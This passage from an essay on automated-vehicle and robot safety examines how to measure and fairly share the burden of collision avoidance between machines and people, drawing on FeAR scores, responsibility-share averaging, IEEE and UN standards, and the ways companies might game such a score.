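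The simulations are better evidence for the method than the theorem, which guarantees safety only for a single time step, with probability $1 - \gamma$. Gonzales and colleagues associate their settings with $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes that probability only 1 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require $\gamma = 0.01$, and the formula would then add at least 1 to the margin. Their barrier function is the same as the walkers', so at 1.5 metres this would use up most of the permitted decrease of 1.25. Even then, if errors at different steps were independent, the probability of staying safe throughout an 80-step encounter would be only about 45 per cent.

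### Choosing the action that restricts people least

These safeguards all make the robot do more, but they don't help it choose between safe actions that affect different people. George and colleagues suggest using FeAR for this. The robot predicts what everyone else will do, then calculates how much each acceleration in a grid of options would restrict each person compared with the robot's expected action. It discards accelerations that would lead to a collision and chooses the best remaining one.

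"Best" needs a definition, because most actions help some people and restrict others. Suppose the robot's expected action would cause a collision, and the robot has three alternatives. The numbers are invented FeAR scores. A positive score means the robot leaves a person fewer collision-free options.

| Action | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Mean | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
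| A | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.03 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Minimising the mean selects A, because the benefits to two people outweigh the restriction on the first person. Minimising the largest score selects B, which treats the worst-affected person best. George and colleagues link this choice to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. Minimising the smallest score selects C, which does one person a big favour and nearly blocks another. George and colleagues tried these criteria, and a count of how many agents the robot restricted, on one agent in a simulated crowd of eight. The chosen actions differed greatly.

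The smallest score seems a poor criterion, because it ignores everyone except the person who benefits most. The mean has a less obvious flaw, because FeAR measures losses and gains on different scales. If the robot takes five options from a person who had ten and gives five to a person who had five, the mean is −0.25, which makes the robot look courteous. Minimising the largest score avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish between restricting one person and restricting ten people by the same amount.

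For a robot in a crowd, a reasonable compromise is to cap how much it may restrict any one person, then minimise the mean restriction, leaving out the benefits. Its objective would also need a term for its own progress, because none of these criteria rewards reaching its destination.

This approach has only been shown in a demonstration so far, in which George and colleagues gave the agent perfect predictions of what the others would do. The calculation also treats those predictions as fixed, so it doesn't account for people changing course in response to the robot.

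### Copying human custom or correcting it

The main argument for copying custom is that people already rely on it. A car that follows the usual pattern needs no signals, and other people mostly guess correctly what it will do. For conventions that burden nobody in particular, such as which side to pass on, there is little reason to do anything else.

Other customs may be unfair. Suppose pedestrians at some crossing make 80 per cent of the correction and drivers make 20, mainly because a pedestrian who insists on going first could get killed. A model trained on recordings of the crossing would learn this split and could label it the pedestrians' responsibility. If self-driving cars copied it and became common, later recordings would include those cars, and the custom would seem even better established. George and colleagues object that such approaches are based on how people currently behave,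 and think many groups need to take part in choosing acceptable norms for machines.

A custom can be fair even if one party takes a large share of the correction. A pedestrian can often stop within a step, while a car that brakes hard may endanger the driver behind. The engineer should ask how much of a burden the correction is for each party, and whether the weaker one would still accept the split if a collision weren't so dangerous for them. The same share may be a much greater burden for someone who walks slowly or can't easily step back onto the kerb.

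When a custom is unfair, a machine can correct it more safely by doing more itself than by expecting more from others. If a car that customarily makes 20 per cent of the needed correction makes 50 instead, and the pedestrian still makes 80, they leave more room than they need. If a car that customarily makes 80 per cent makes only 50, and the pedestrian still makes 20, their combined correction is too small. An engineer can therefore relieve the weaker party without first getting everyone to agree, though the interaction will take somewhat longer. The machine may not be able to give way every time, since some people push ahead when they know it will yield.

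Cars that take their share could create a new risk. Pedestrians who meet many of them may learn to make only 50 per cent of the needed correction. When those pedestrians meet a human driver who still makes 20 per cent, the total is 70 per cent, the same as in the mismatch between the robot and the person. They would be worse off than before the machines arrived, unless they could easily tell the two kinds of car apart.

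This is a reason to change such a custom openly, with visible markings on the cars or a priority rule that binds every driver at the crossing, rather than leave the burden on pedestrians. Until such a rule exists, a car can plan to make half of the correction while keeping enough room to make all of it.

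## Assessing how an agent shares the burden of safety

A robot may have no collisions because it gives way to people or because they give way to it, so counting collisions can't show who avoided whom. In Vassallo and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the robot never reacted to anyone, so the walkers had to make every correction.

The difference matters once the robot meets someone who isn't paying attention. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand doesn't notice the robot. A robot that relies entirely on others still has a 37 per cent chance of making its first thousand crossings without hitting anyone, but its responsibility share would be close to zero within the first few dozen crossings.

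A high share isn't always good. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian steps out, and braking at 4 metres per second squared would be enough to avoid them. The driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6. If the front car brakes at 4, the two cars stay at least 9 metres apart. If it brakes at 8, the driver behind would need another 4.7 metres to stop, and hits it. The harder braking counts as a larger contribution to the pedestrian's safety but a negative one to the safety of the driver behind, so an assessor must look at every pair the machine affects.

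### From encounters to a comparison

An assessment could have six steps:

1. Fix the safety condition and the desired controls in writing before calculating any results.
2. Select the encounters where the desired controls together would have broken the condition by more than the measurement error.
3. Estimate the correction that the machine made in each encounter, and the correction that everyone else made.
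4. Compare the machine with people in matched situations.
5. Repeat the calculation over a range of plausible baselines.
6. Report the shares beside collisions, near misses and delay.

The assessor chooses the baseline first because it determines which encounters count as conflicts. An assessor who chose it after seeing the results could pick a speed that makes the machine look better.

Selecting encounters by how people or machines responded would bias the result. Databases of near misses often select them this way. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used an American driving study that flagged dangerous moments partly by strong deceleration. Suppose a machine makes 80 per cent of the correction in half of its encounters and 20 per cent in the rest. If the assessor keeps only the encounters where the machine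 braked hard, its average share will appear to be 80 per cent instead of 50.

Remy and colleagues suggest deciding which agents belong in an encounter by using reachability methods, which calculate where each agent could get to in the time available.

To compare a machine with people, the assessor has to match encounters by each agent's role as well as by place and speed. Olivier and colleagues found that the walker who passes second contributes more to avoiding a collision, so a machine that usually passes first will have a lower average share than people who usually pass second.

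| | Share when passing first | Share when passing second | Encounters passing second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 45% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| People | 40% | 60% | 60% | 52% |

The machine does more than people in both roles and still looks worse overall. The safety charity RoSPA similarly warns that aggregate comparisons of automated vehicles with human drivers may hide important differences. Human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so the assessor also has to decide which people to compare the machine with.

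The comparison needs about 560 independent encounters in each group to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points, if shares typically vary by 30 points from one encounter to the next. Moments from the same queue at a junction are not independent, so a hundred of them count as fewer than a hundred encounters.

### Averaging the shares

Suppose a machine has three encounters, with corrections in metres per second, and the other party always makes up whatever the machine leaves undone.

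| Needed correction | Machine's correction | Others' correction | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |

The mean of the three shares is 50 per cent. The pooled share, which is the machine's total correction divided by the total needed, is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4}{2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5} = \frac{1.3}{3.5} \approx 37\%.$$

The mean share is the fraction of the correction the machine makes in an average encounter, with a slight adjustment counting as much as an emergency. The pooled share is the machine's fraction of the total correction across all encounters. The pooled share is the better measure of whether the machine leaves other people to do most of the avoiding.

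The gap between the two figures shows that this machine does more than its share of the correcting when little is at stake, but leaves most of it to others when a lot is. Neither average shows this by itself, so an assessor should also report shares separately for small and large corrections. Pooling corrections only makes sense when they are in the same units and mean roughly the same thing. Adding a pedestrian's change of pace to a lorry's braking, for example, would produce a meaningless number.

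Overcorrection can distort both averages. If the machine had corrected by 1.5 in the last encounter, its share there would be 300 per cent, and its mean share would rise to 123 per cent. It seems better to count each contribution only up to the needed correction and report the excess separately. Negative contributions should stay in the averages, because they made the situation worse.

An invented report on two delivery robots, each with 1,000 encounters, shows why the other measures belong beside the share.

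| | Robot A | Robot B | People, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaps under half a metre | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Pooled share | 12% | 85% | 50% |
| Average delay to itself | 0.3 s | 6.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Sudden stops by someone behind | 2 | 40 | 6 |

The first two rows give no reason to prefer either robot. Robot A saves time by making others move, and Robot B gives way so abruptly that it causes problems for those behind it. A buyer who saw only the shares might choose B, although both robots need improvement.

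### Assumptions about other road users

Existing standards and rules assess automated cars in other ways. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers what an automated car's safety model assumes about other road users. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the limits that developers must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how quickly a pedestrian might move. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) distinguishes what is reasonably foreseeable from the theoretical worst case, which can be far more extreme. For example, the overview cites an average speed of 1.5 metres per second for pedestrians at one type of crossing, and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running into the road.

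These assumptions affect how much a machine has to do. In the earlier safe-distance example, a car following at 20 metres per second needed a gap of 36.3 metres if the car ahead could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. According to the overview, German rules allow an assumed braking rate of up to 10 metres per second squared, which would raise the gap to 41.3 metres.

IEEE 2846a, an amendment to IEEE 2846, adds scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, was published in April 2025 to help developers apply the standard's assumptions about how other road users behave. IEEE defines the scope of all three documents in terms of these assumptions, so a car could conform to the documents and still leave most of the correction to other road users.

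### Human drivers as the benchmark

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver that help to determine which crashes a human could have prevented. In the first model, the driver notices another car cutting in once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, then brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. In the second, the driver brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 6 metres per second squared.

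Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 recorded cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let a model take over. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to sideways movement.

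The crash comparison favours the humans, because every recorded driver had avoided a crash. The differences in timing are better evidence that neither model represents a competent and careful driver well. A car could outperform the first model and still crash where real drivers didn't.

These simulations also can't measure each party's share of responsibility for avoiding the crash, because the car cutting in follows its recorded path whatever the model does. The simulations test whether one party could have prevented the crash by itself. Measuring shares would require a simulated driver who can react while cutting in.

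Newer UN rules cover fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved them in June and that they require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation, number 185, can't take effect before late January 2027, because a treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object.

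Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present an evidence-based "safety case" for their system instead of passing a fixed set of tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the official guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general comparator. Under the amendment, manufacturers should explain how they apply the comparator, and no single approach is presumed better. A manufacturer could therefore use responsibility shares as evidence, but the comparator doesn't require it to.

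The British standard is similar. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a set of safety principles. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), these must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them. Consultation on the draft principles ran until 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says the final version will go to Parliament in 2027. A responsibility share would fit most naturally under interaction with other road users, one of the draft's five themes.

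The second aim matters when assessing shares of responsibility because it covers everyone on the road. A car could have fewer crashes than a human driver but force others into sudden manoeuvres that cause crashes elsewhere. The roads might then be no safer, despite the car's better record.

### Who started it and who responded

Regulators are also looking at indicators that warn of danger before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested such indicators on data including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. These indicators help find dangerous encounters, but they don't show which driver closed the gap.

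Recording who started a conflict and who responded adds some of the missing information. IEEE's overview lists this distinction among the attributes of safety models. An analyst can apply it to a driverless fleet by labelling each conflict in the fleet's records. A fleet that starts 60 of 100 conflicts is often the source of the trouble, even if other drivers prevent every crash, while a fleet that starts only 5 rarely is.

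Labelling an agent the initiator or the responder doesn't measure how much of the correction it made. Suppose a driver cuts in front of a robotaxi, then accelerates away, making 70 per cent of the needed correction and leaving the robotaxi, the responder, to make 30 per cent. In another cut-in, the robotaxi might have to make the whole correction. Labelling roles also requires a norm and a starting time, for the same reasons as in crash reconstruction. If the robotaxi had sped up a few seconds earlier to close the gap, the analyst might label it the initiator.

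An assessor can use these assumptions, benchmarks, indicators and role labels to decide which encounters to examine and which human drivers might serve as a comparison, but none of them directly measures a party's share of responsibility.

### Do different methods agree?

An estimate of an agent's share of the burden would be more credible if different methods gave compatible results for the same encounters. To check this, researchers could estimate offsets, deviation weights and FeAR scores from one set of recordings, using the same safety condition throughout. George and colleagues' measure can accommodate different safety conditions, because it can exclude options that lead to near-collisions or traffic violations as well as those that lead to collisions.

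The two walkers are 1.5 metres apart, and each can choose any speed from −1 to 1 metre per second in steps of 0.1. A speed is permitted only if it meets the safety condition. We take advancing at 1 metre per second as both the desired and the expected action. When the left walker makes 80 per cent of the correction, the right walker has 17 permitted speeds, compared with 5 if the left walker had walked on. The left walker's FeAR score toward the right is (5 − 17)/5, or −2.4. The right walker, who makes the other 20 per cent, scores −0.6. Both scores are negative, so both walkers are courteous by this measure, and the left walker, who corrects more, is more courteous.

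FeAR clips scores at −1. When the walkers split the correction evenly, each scores −1.6 before clipping, so a walker who makes 50 per cent of the correction and one who makes 80 per cent both get −1 on the published measure. A comparison should use the unclipped scores, because clipping alone may produce disagreement.

The methods can disagree in some cases because the desired and expected actions can differ, but researchers should be able to predict those disagreements from the definitions. If offsets and weights rank the same drivers differently for no identifiable reason, an assessor shouldn't use either ranking to approve a machine.

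### Does the share travel?

Learned shares also need testing beyond the single intersection that Remy and colleagues used. A model trained at some intersections should predict behaviour at others, including in places with different customs, and should rank machines in the same order at each one. If one robotaxi appears more accommodating than another in Phoenix but less so in Munich, the assessor needs to know why before publishing either result.

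The people a machine meets are one possible reason its share of the correction varies. Suppose a car always makes whatever correction others leave undone. Its share would be 40 per cent in a city where people make 60 per cent of the correction, and 80 per cent in a city where they make 20 per cent, even with identical software.

To separate the machine's behavior from the effect of its surroundings, an assessor can test it with the same set of partners everywhere, on a track or in simulation. One partner could make none of the correction, another could make half of it, and a third could make all of it. A good machine should avoid a collision with the first and make reasonable progress with the third. The recordings from each city would then show what happens when real people replace these partners.

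Visible markings could also change the results. GlobalAutoRegs describes a Japanese proposal for a lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. In surveys in four countries, about 70 per cent of respondents supported making self-driving cars visibly different. If people push ahead of marked cars more often, a car's share of the safety burden will rise after it gets the lamp, even though its driving hasn't changed. An assessor should therefore avoid comparing marked cars in one city with unmarked cars in another.

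### Tuning a machine to the score

Once a share affects approval or sales, companies will have a reason to raise it. The easiest way is to declare a more extreme desired control. For example, a company could declare the machine's desired speed to be 1 metre per second higher in each of the three encounters. The machine's movements would stay the same, but the needed corrections would become 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and its own corrections would become 1.4, 1.5 and 1.4. Its pooled share would rise from 37 to 66 per cent, and its mean share from 50 to 72 per cent.

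The assessor should therefore choose the baseline instead of accepting the company's. This may be unavoidable for "end-to-end" systems, an issue Japan has raised with UN regulators. In these systems, a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, so there may be no separate plan that an assessor could use as the system's desired control.

Another safeguard is to report how far other people departed from what they wanted to do. In the example, they corrected by 2.2 metres per second in total. The machine's false claim doesn't change that figure, which depends only on their own desired speeds and what they did.

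A machine could also create easy conflicts and then resolve them. Suppose that in seven encounters it drives toward a person a little too fast, then makes the whole correction of 0.1 itself. Adding these encounters to the original three raises its mean share from 50 to 85 per cent. Its pooled share rises only from 37 to 48 per cent, which is another reason to prefer the pooled measure. Leaving out very small corrections would remove the benefit, but the company could then create slightly larger ones.

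An agent's shifting of the safety burden onto people is hardest to detect when it happens before the recording starts. If a car approaches aggressively from far away, people may slow down early, and a constant-velocity baseline will miss that slowdown. An assessor can look for this by measuring people's speeds further back and comparing them with speeds at the same place when no machine is near.

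Before anyone adopts a score, a separate team should try to raise it without improving how the machine behaves toward others. If the score rises while collisions, delay and the burden on others stay the same or get worse, it isn't ready for use in approving vehicles.
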